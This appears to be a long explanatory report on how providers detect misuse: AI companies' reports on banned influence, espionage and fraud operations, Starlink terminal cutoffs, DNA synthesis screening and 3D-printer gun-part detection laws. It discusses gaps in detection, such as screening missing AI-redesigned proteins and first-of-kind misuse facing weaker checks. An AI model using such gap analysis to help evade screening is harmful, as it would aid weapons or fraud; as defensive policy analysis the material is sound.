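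Without such disclosures, investigators may have to rely on signs of coordination between accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, so the misuse was the covert campaign rather than the content of any one comment.

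An AI company may discover a propaganda campaign before the public does, since the operators often use its model to plan the campaign and write the material. A social network usually finds out when the posts are already circulating. However, Anthropic says it can't follow a campaign once it goes live. It then depends on public research and other companies' data to find out whether anybody read the posts.

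In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the methods used in a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic also disrupted. The attackers had used Claude to run much of the operation, which let Anthropic examine their requests. Their targets included Windows computers and Microsoft email accounts, so Microsoft is better placed to see what happens on the victims' side. Google also published findings this year in a tracker of attempts to distil AI models.

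Even with all this information, investigators are often unsure who is behind an account. Anthropic banned the accounts of a person who used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghur fighters' contacts in Syria, though it has only low confidence that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### Who notices first

Anthropic's September report says, at least roughly, where the lead came from for each of the nine influence operations it describes. Seven leads came from the company's own detections or investigations, and two came from outside. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told it about suspicious activity in Kenya, where someone was producing political posts in batches of 50 and using the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic mentions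 no outside tip in its six weapons cases.

This suggests that the maker usually notices first, but an internal investigation may itself begin with something a journalist published. The list also leaves out every operation that Anthropic missed, including any that outsiders noticed and never reported to it. In an earlier case, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) acknowledges that recent public reporting led the company to many accounts belonging to North Korean workers, who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. Private exchanges of intelligence then helped the company find more.

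OpenAI has also relied on leads from other companies. In July 2026 it announced that it had banned a network of scammers, probably in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, who used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling fraud. According to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), the first lead came from WhatsApp. OpenAI then found more evidence in its own records, including internal notices the scammers had drafted and mentions of victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but it couldn't calculate the network's total takings.

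A small clue sometimes leads investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

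OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a more successful Russian operation, which used accounts linked to a front organisation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create the campaign's material with its models. OpenAI still rated the operation Category 5 on a six-category scale of how far propaganda spreads, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted. If the operators had written their reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have had very little to find.

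### Bans and warnings to other companies

A banned customer keeps everything the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The finished system runs on local computers with a different AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance. The Yemen cell had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

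Banned customers may also come back. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days of the ban in May 2026. Anthropic therefore tries to learn the habits of each group it bans, so that its software can detect the group if it returns under another name.

Finding one case of misuse also helps a company detect later customers who attempt something similar. In 2025 Anthropic banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data and extort money from organisations including hospitals and emergency services, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It began to develop a classifier for that kind of activity only after the ban. The timing is understandable, but it means that someone who invents a new form of misuse will often face weaker checks than the people who copy it.

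Companies share what they find because each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make the pictures. A company that supplied only the picture model would have had little reason to suspect a dating fraud. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps in their stores.

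### How long misuse lasts before a ban

The companies rarely publish both the date misuse began and the date of the ban. But the details published about several of Anthropic's cases put bounds on how long the misuse lasted.

| Case | What the dates show | Time before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month | About a month or more |
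| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Detected in mid-September; bans over the next ten days | Unknown, because the start date is missing |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Publishing by 11 September 2025; ban no earlier than December | More than 11 weeks |
| Attacks on European political organisations by one French-speaking activist, 2026 | The campaign ran for a month | About a month |
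| Dating apps, 2026 | Anthropic examined two weeks of activity in April | At least two weeks |
| Russian drone swarm, 2026 | Work began in mid-May; ban no later than August | At most three and a half months |
| Yemen weapons cell | No dates | Unknown, but long enough to test a rocket |

The September report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of these limits come from that period, and they suggest that stopping an operation often takes weeks or months.

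Whether that is fast enough depends on the harm. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone seems to have read them, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it acted early. In Moldova, it acted too late. A former editor of a Russian state outlet there, who used Claude to write news articles, spread invented claims about the president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic banned the account at least two months after the vote.

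Computer intrusions can be much quicker. Anthropic investigated criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can limit the number of later victims, but only a check that runs while a request is being processed could have protected that company.

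### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched its methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

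They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. A curious beginner who accidentally produced a dangerous computer worm would then score zero for having no malicious intent. When the points are added, that case still gets points for the other factors. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

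Most users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

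The study also casts doubt on some obvious warning signs. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The user's technical skill had a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it had linked the techniques into a largely automated operation. Software that only counted suspicious techniques could have missed how serious this was, and Anthropic says it is now developing signals for this kind of automated activity.

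The researchers chose the 832 accounts from a larger group that Anthropic had banned, because these had enough detail to analyse. The study therefore can't show whether attackers Anthropic misses behave in the same way, and it probably under-represents skilled attackers who leave few traces.

The selection also makes the increase in risk hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also note that users asked for more work inside victims' networks and less standalone malware. This is some evidence that behaviour changed, although the accounts Anthropic caught would have shifted in the same direction if it had become better at spotting work inside networks. Its classifiers also feed into the risk score, so changes to them could affect the figures.

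### Starlink terminals

Few physical products stay as closely connected to their maker as a Starlink terminal, the dish that SpaceX supplies to customers of its satellite internet service. The terminal works only through SpaceX's network, so the company knows roughly where it is and can disconnect it. But SpaceX knows much less than an AI company about what its customers are doing, because most internet traffic is encrypted.

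In October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink executive, announced that SpaceX had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Criminal gangs there run online frauds from guarded compounds, often using trafficked workers. Dreyer said that SpaceX had identified the terminals proactively. But journalists had reported in February that the compounds were using Starlink, and the US senator Maggie Hassan wrote to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, about it in July. SpaceX may have been investigating privately, but on the public record outsiders noticed the problem first.

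SpaceX could act without reading anyone's messages, because the locations of many compounds were public and a large cluster of terminals beside one was strong evidence of misuse, even if a few belonged to innocent neighbours. The company therefore probably had the data it needed well before October, but lacked either a reason to look or the will to act.

Location was a weaker signal in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces depend on Starlink and Russian forces were using unauthorised terminals along the same front line. The warning again came from outside the company, in January 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry asked SpaceX for help after finding terminals on Russian attack drones. SpaceX introduced restrictions within days, and in February it and the ministry limited service in the country to approved terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov,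 soon said that the Russian terminals had stopped working.

With this list, Ukraine decides which users are legitimate and SpaceX disconnects the rest, so SpaceX no longer has to work out from a terminal's behaviour who is using it. Honest owners who haven't registered also lose their connection.

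## Checking DNA orders against lists of dangerous sequences

A DNA company has to look for misuse before it ships anything. This is easier for a DNA company than for most makers because the order completely describes the product, so the company can compare it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making any DNA.

Some companies have checked DNA orders against lists of dangerous sequences for more than twenty years. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed that they could make live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them said they meant it as a warning. Blue Heron Biotech was among the first companies to screen its orders. According to Epstein and colleagues, it agreed after the anthrax letters of 2001 to test Blackwatch, a program that compared orders with the genomes of agents the US government considered especially dangerous. Many other companies screened only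 some of their orders, or none. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox virus DNA delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped design the fragment to pose as little hazard as possible.

### From order to decision

Much of the industry follows a protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies formed in 2009. Its members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026).

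When an order arrives, software compares it with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one general database, such as GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's collection of publicly available sequences. The general database is needed because related organisms share many genes. If a sequence from a dangerous bacterium also occurs in a common soil microbe, a match with the dangerous one is weak evidence of a threat. US government guidance from 2010 therefore asked companies to find the known sequence closest to the order, and to follow up if that match belonged to a regulated agent.

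The software also translates the order into protein. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three normally specifies one building block of a protein. Different groups can specify the same block, so two genes with different letters can produce identical proteins. Reading can begin at any of three positions on either of DNA's two strands, which gives six possible translations. The guidance recommended comparing all six with known proteins.

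An expert then reviews any match with a regulated pathogen or toxin. Under the consortium's protocol, the expert can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. The further checks matter because a sequence of concern may have a legitimate use.

Expert review is also the expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with a faster and cheaper automatic comparison against a fixed list, which they would keep up to date. Critics objected that this was less effective than what many companies were already doing, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. But their concern about cost was reasonable. Baum and colleagues report that the price of synthetic DNA has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002. Experts' time has not become cheaper at the same rate, so each false alarm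 takes up a larger share of what the company earns from an order.

### Why DNA suits this kind of check

Governments had lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins before anyone screened DNA orders. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which it regards as a severe threat to public health and safety, and a separate list of goods that need an export licence. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, has its own list. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of most of these agents, so a company can turn a list of names into a list of sequences to check orders against. An AI company that wants to stop phishing has no comparable official list of prohibited emails.

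The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relied on these lists in its 2010 guidance. Companies that followed them did not have to judge which organisms were dangerous. Restricting a microbe's DNA would also have been odd when people could legally buy the microbe itself.

A match with a listed agent is also fairly strong evidence by the standards of misuse detection. Most laboratories never order anything that resembles smallpox or ricin, so a company can clear most of its customers without questioning them. The argument from intent still applies, but mainly to the few customers whose orders match something on a list.

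### Where the lists fall short

The official lists name organisms and toxins, but the risk comes from what a piece of DNA does. Dangerous bacteria have many genes for routine tasks such as digesting sugar, and these are no more dangerous than the same genes in a harmless species. Conversely, a gene from an unlisted organism might make a pathogen more dangerous. A US National Academies study concluded in 2010 that no one could yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. HHS accepted that unlisted sequences could be risky and said companies could screen for them, but it turned down requests to supply a database of them.

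This left companies to compile much of the list themselves. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that they did so independently, so two companies might reach different decisions about the same order. One response is the Common Mechanism, free and open-source screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Companies that use the same software will make more consistent decisions, but they will also miss the same dangerous sequences.

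Broadening a definition to cover more threats can also make it cover legitimate orders. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus by its similarity to known strains. This definition arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious felony. Two years later a federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

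Many orders match because the customer legitimately needs a dangerous sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, buys fragments of the mpox and smallpox viruses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. Vaccine developers have similar needs. Better software can help a company flag fewer harmless sequences, but the matches in these orders are correct, so the company has to learn about the customer instead.

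AI has made the problem of unknown function more pressing. A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025 found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After its developers corrected it, the software caught far more of the versions likely to work. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that list-based policies may quickly become obsolete for this reason.

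A miss of this kind is less serious if the redesigned protein doesn't work. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes later experiments with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience, in which researchers used safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and measured what the AI-generated versions did. Versions with the right predicted structure did not necessarily keep the original function, so the number of designs that get past the software probably overstates the number of working toxins. This is only partly reassuring, because a company looking at an order can't tell which designs would fail.

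Mehta and Hopkins recommend judging screening tools by whether they can recognise dangerous functions, not only entries in a fixed database. That would address the basic weakness of lists, but it requires predicting function, which is still difficult. The necessary data are becoming easier to collect. NIST and two partners recently measured the activity of about 40,000 AI-generated enzyme variants in just over two months.

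### What NIST's monthly test measures

Since August 2025, NIST has provided a monthly test of how well companies recognise dangerous sequences. Each test contains 1,000 sequences, of which NIST has classified 200 as dangerous and 200 as harmless. The other 600 don't count towards the score. A company marks each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and sends its answers to one of three organisations that run the test with NIST. That organisation then passes on the results without the company's name.

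The results are good. In July 2026 the median sensitivity was 0.9675, so a typical company flagged about 193 or 194 of the 200 dangerous sequences. The median accuracy, the share of all 400 graded sequences marked correctly, was 0.9788. A company with both median scores would have wrongly flagged about two of the 200 harmless sequences, a false-positive rate of around 1%.

To pass, a company needs a sensitivity above 0.95 but an accuracy above only 0.75. If it flagged all 200 dangerous sequences, it could also flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. The pass mark puts much more weight on catching threats than on avoiding false alarms. This makes some sense when a missed order could contribute to an epidemic and a false alarm takes up an expert's time. But a company that only just passed would probably give its experts a large number of harmless orders to review, and Axelsson's point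 that people lose faith in unreliable alarms applies to those experts too.

The false-positive rate in ordinary business could well be lower than in NIST's test, because a useful test includes harmless sequences that are hard to tell from dangerous ones, while most real orders look nothing like a pathogen. But NIST's rate doesn't include honest customers who order dangerous sequences. Flagging a vaccine laboratory's order for part of a listed virus, for example, would count as a success in the test.

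A single month's score is also less precise than four decimal places suggest. If a company catches 193 of 200 dangerous sequences, its true sensitivity on sequences of that kind could plausibly be from about 93% to 98%. One test can't reliably show that such a company is above the 95% pass mark, but several months of combined results could.

The more important limitation is that the test grades companies only on sequences somebody has already classified, so a company can score very well and still be unable to recognise a new threat. NIST also revises the test in response to feedback, and removes sequences from the dangerous group if they turn out not to be a concern. These revisions make the test fairer, but they could also account for part of any improvement in scores.

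The test also examines a company's software more than its behaviour, because a company that knows it is being tested can mark a sequence correctly without showing that its staff would investigate a real order. Taking part is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest screening may never appear in the results. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

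Real orders are a harder test. In an exercise run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 36 of 38 providers shipped material that they arguably should have stopped, although the industry consortium replied that the customers were known and legitimate. The result is hard to interpret when the customer is reputable, because a company that ships the order may have missed the sequence, or may have noticed it and trusted the buyer.

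Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. They also want companies and governments to disclose little enough that a criminal can't easily find out which providers are careless. This is sensible, but it also makes it harder for honest laboratories to avoid those providers. A public list of providers that meet a minimum standard would help these laboratories without publishing anyone's score.

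### Screening an order without reading it

Some customers object to screening because their orders are trade secrets. A drug company's new protein may be very valuable, and a competitor could learn how to make it from its sequence. The DNA company has to see the sequence, but the customer may not want a third party to see it.

Blackwatch kept its database at the DNA company, so orders never had to leave. But if every supplier has a copy of a detailed database of dangerous sequences, somebody may steal one and use it to learn what is dangerous and what screening covers. A central service can protect the database better, but in an ordinary system suppliers would then have to send it their customers' orders.

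SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT in 2019 and now belongs to a foundation in Switzerland, keeps both the order and the database private. Baum and colleagues, who designed it, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short, overlapping pieces.
2. It turns each piece into a code, with help from a set of separate computers called keyservers. These hold a secret key but never see the pieces themselves, because the software disguises each piece before sending it and removes the disguise afterwards.
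3. A central database contains pieces of dangerous sequences in the same coded form. It compares the codes and tells the DNA company whether any of them match.
4. If there is a match, and the customer has no authorisation for that sequence, the company refuses to make it.

The pieces are so short that, without the secret key, someone could put every possible piece through the public coding method and find which one produced a given code. The keyservers also limit how many codes a company can request, so it can't work out the database by trial and error. Each keyserver holds only part of the key, and the system regularly changes these parts, so an attacker would have to break into several keyservers at about the same time.

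If nothing matches, the check reveals to the central database only the order's length and possibly whether it shares a piece with another order. If something matches, the check reveals which dangerous sequence the order contains. The customer therefore gives up some privacy only when there is a reason for concern, which seems to answer most of the trade-secret objection. However, the DNA company's own staff can still read the order.

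SecureDNA is also designed to work without expert review. Ordinary screening software looks for sequences that resemble dangerous ones, so it produces borderline cases that a person has to resolve. SecureDNA looks for exact matches with pieces of dangerous sequences, or with altered pieces that its designers predict would still work. The designers remove any piece that also occurs in a known harmless sequence, so those sequences can't cause false alarms, though newly discovered harmless ones might.

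The designers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had manufactured, and report very few false alarms. This is good evidence that the system wouldn't inconvenience many honest customers. But real orders contain hardly any misuse, so the trial provides little evidence about how many dangerous orders the system would miss. The system also has to predict what altered sequences do from their letters alone, which is difficult.

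Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software alone can't stop a manufacturer from making whatever it likes. They assume that commercial suppliers will cooperate because they want to comply with the law and limit their liability. The database issues a signed, dated receipt for every order it screens, which a company could show to a regulator, but how useful the receipt is depends on whether anybody requires it.

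### The law in December 2026

DNA screening in the United States has been voluntary for most of its history. HHS's 2010 guidance had no legal force, although a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread. In 2023, HHS replaced the guidance with a broader but still voluntary version. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, HHS's emergency preparedness office, the guidance also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory) check what their devices are about to make.

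In April 2024 the White House tried to strengthen screening with a framework that said scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages, the first beginning in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026. But President Donald Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. In May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline by about 15 months.

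The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), appeared on 5 November 2026. It will take effect in stages and come fully into force in October 2027, when it will also replace parts of the 2023 guidance. Like the 2024 framework, it applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, but it has stronger means of enforcement.

The new policy requires suppliers to send orders to a screening service that NIST has verified, whereas suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, which include verifying customers, reporting flagged orders to federal authorities and keeping records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern, which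 HHS declined to do in 2010.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The nonprofit, which campaigns for wider screening laws, welcomes the policy's plan for NIST to test screening services and suppliers with simulated attacks. These tests should measure real performance better than a monthly test that companies know they are taking.

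Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. About a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but the policy doesn't require it. A supplier with only private customers has little financial reason to screen.

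Three specialists cautiously welcomed the policy in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a company. She regards screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

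| Measure | Status | Whose orders it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Voluntary; the new national policy will replace parts of it | Any customer's, if the supplier chooses to follow it |
| White House framework, 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists' |
| National policy (NSTM-6), 2026 | Issued; fully in force in October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists' |
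| Senate bill S. 3741 | Not yet law | Private customers' as well |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All customers' of businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

Congress could close the gap for private customers. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. Neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one bill for the next Congress.

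Large DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, partly because suppliers that screen orders currently compete with others that save money by not screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). AI companies would also benefit from mandatory screening, because a dangerous answer from one of their models would do less harm if the user couldn't buy the DNA.

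The European Commission proposed a broader duty in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In June 2026 EU ministers agreed on a companion directive, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). They were still divided over the main regulation, which contains the screening duty, because they disagreed about how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, as Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported.

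## Checking 3D print files for gun parts

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could lead to consumer 3D printers comparing each design with known gun parts and refusing to print anything too similar. This check is similar to DNA screening but harder, because an object's shape is much weaker evidence of its purpose than a gene's sequence is.

### What the printer receives

A design for a 3D printer usually starts as a file that describes an object's surface. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains, a program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and converts them into code. The printer's firmware follows the code. *C3PO* (2018), a research paper on recognising weapons during printing, describes this code as instructions for moving the printer's parts and squeezing out melted plastic. Neither the surface nor the movements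 show what the object is for.

A firearms-blueprint detection algorithm is a program that checks whether a printer could use a 3D print file to make a gun or an illegal gun part. The usual proposal is to compare the shape in the file with a library of known gun parts and refuse the job if the two are similar enough. Somebody has to decide how close a match to require, and a stricter requirement will block fewer harmless objects but miss more variations on known parts.

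The check could run in the slicer or in the printer. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) described three arrangements. The printer's firmware could examine the code, or the printer could accept jobs only from a single slicer with the check built in, or from several approved slicers that would each have to prove their identity. The slicer is the easiest place because it has the complete model, whereas firmware has to work out the shape from a long list of movements. *C3PO* did this by turning the movements back into images. It also considered putting three cameras inside the printer, but a camera can't recognise anything until printing has begun.

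### Why shape is weak evidence of purpose

Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that even expensive engineering software can't determine what a part does. It can calculate where a spring will come under stress, but not whether the spring belongs in a door or a catapult. A plain tube could be part of a gun, a lamp or a garden irrigation system. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

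A match between two DNA sequences is better evidence of a common origin than a match between two shapes, because long sequences rarely match by chance. There are more than a million trillion trillion possible sequences of 50 letters, so if a DNA order shares 50 letters with a virus, the two almost certainly have a common origin. Two shapes can match because they solve the same mechanical problem. Two engineers who have never heard of each other will both design a tube if they need to carry water.

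Comparing files against a library of known shapes will also miss some working gun parts because, as Weinberg notes, there are many ways to design any one part.

A match is therefore useful evidence only if people making guns print that part much more often than everyone else does. This isn't true of tubes, but it probably is of machine-gun conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously, because few people have an innocent reason to print one. New York's law covers these devices, but it also covers unfinished frames and receivers (the body that holds a gun's other parts) and any "major component of a firearm", so more ordinary hardware will resemble something on its list.

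A DNA company can also ask an expert to look at a doubtful order and phone the customer, while a printer in somebody's garage has to accept or reject a job without human review. On Thingiverse, a website where people share designs, AI software flags suspicious uploads and a human moderator decides whether to remove them, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*. 3D Printing Industry's *Platform tightens controls amid regulatory pressure over 3D printed firearm files* reports that the Manhattan district attorney's office says its tests later found significantly fewer weapon files on the site. Human review is practical for a website partly because it needs to check a design only once, when somebody uploads it, while a printer would have to check every job.

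### How accurate the detectors are

The best public evidence comes from Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. The researchers collected 28 designs for conversion devices that fit Glock pistols and generated thousands of disguised versions. They tested several detectors on about 4,000 of these and 1,000 harmless models, including everyday objects and mechanical parts.

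The most accurate detector used no AI. It calculated how each surface would naturally vibrate, which depends on its shape, and compared that vibration pattern with the patterns of the known devices. It missed two of the roughly 4,000 devices and flagged none of the harmless models. Two AI detectors did nearly as well. A program that recognised only exact copies of known files did no better than chance.

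These impressive results show that software can reliably recognise at least one kind of gun part. But the test covers only that kind, and the researchers say a genuinely new design would go undetected. NIST's test of DNA screening has the same limitation. The 4,000 devices are also variations on only 28 designs, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent designs would.

The false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless files could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong refusals per million harmless print jobs. The researchers want a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would mean fewer than 100 wrong refusals per million. To be reasonably sure of meeting that target, they would need to test about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, if 10 of a million jobs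 were gun parts and the detector caught them all, only about 1 refusal in 11 would be correct.

Wrongly refusing a print does less damage than a wrongful ban, because the owner loses one print rather than the use of the printer. Repeated refusals could still be maddening for a small business that needs the same bracket every day.

Earlier research was less accurate. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) trained a program to sort pictures of objects into ten classes, four of which were guns. The others included toy guns and objects that looked like guns, which made the test harder in that respect. The program was right 98.16% of the time. If it wrongly flagged harmless print jobs at its overall error rate of 1.84%, it would refuse 18,400 of every million.

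Companies already sell or are developing their own detectors. *Daring AM*, a column on the trade site 3DPrint.com, describes a project by the printer-management company 3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University, and a product from Print&Go called 3D GUN'T. Neither company seems to have published error rates, and legislators had to vote without knowing them. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* said that everything would depend on the project's detection rates, and that false positives should ideally be zero.

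### The laws in New York, Washington and California

New York acted first, when its governor signed the requirement in May 2026 as part of the state budget. According to the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the state must convene a working group of experts in subjects such as 3D printing, AI and firearms regulation within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for blocking technology, and officials have another nine months to turn them into rules.

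The ban on selling printers without the technology starts one year after the rules come out, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The law doesn't include a start year, but these steps add up to about three years, so the ban could begin in 2029. Violators can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per printer. The law exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves the sale. It also applies to machines that cut objects out of solid material, though public debate has mostly focused on 3D printers.

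The law allows the state to keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer companies, qualified software vendors and other experts could use the library to develop detectors but couldn't publish its contents.

The working group can also delay the whole scheme. If it reports that blocking technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind, and the law sets no deadline for that. This makes the law less reckless than some critics suggest, since it doesn't require companies to install technology that may not work. It also means New York has not yet decided what an acceptable detector is.

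Washington's House Bill 2321 was much more ambitious. It would have banned sales of printers without blocking features after July 2027 and required the attorney general to create a database of gun designs by August 2026. The check would have had to work "with a high degree of reliability" and withstand attempts to bypass it by a user with significant technical skill, though it didn't have to be perfect. The bill stalled in committee, and BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead from 12 March 2026. Less than two weeks later, Governor Bob Ferguson signed a different bill, HB 2320, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026). States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that this law prohibits people from using 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines to make certain guns and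 conversion devices. It also targets the digital files, but doesn't require printers to have blocking features.

California's bill, AB 2047, changed substantially before it passed. The June version would have banned the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It required the state's justice department to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) identified no existing performance standards for these algorithms and expressed doubt that the department had the expertise to write them.

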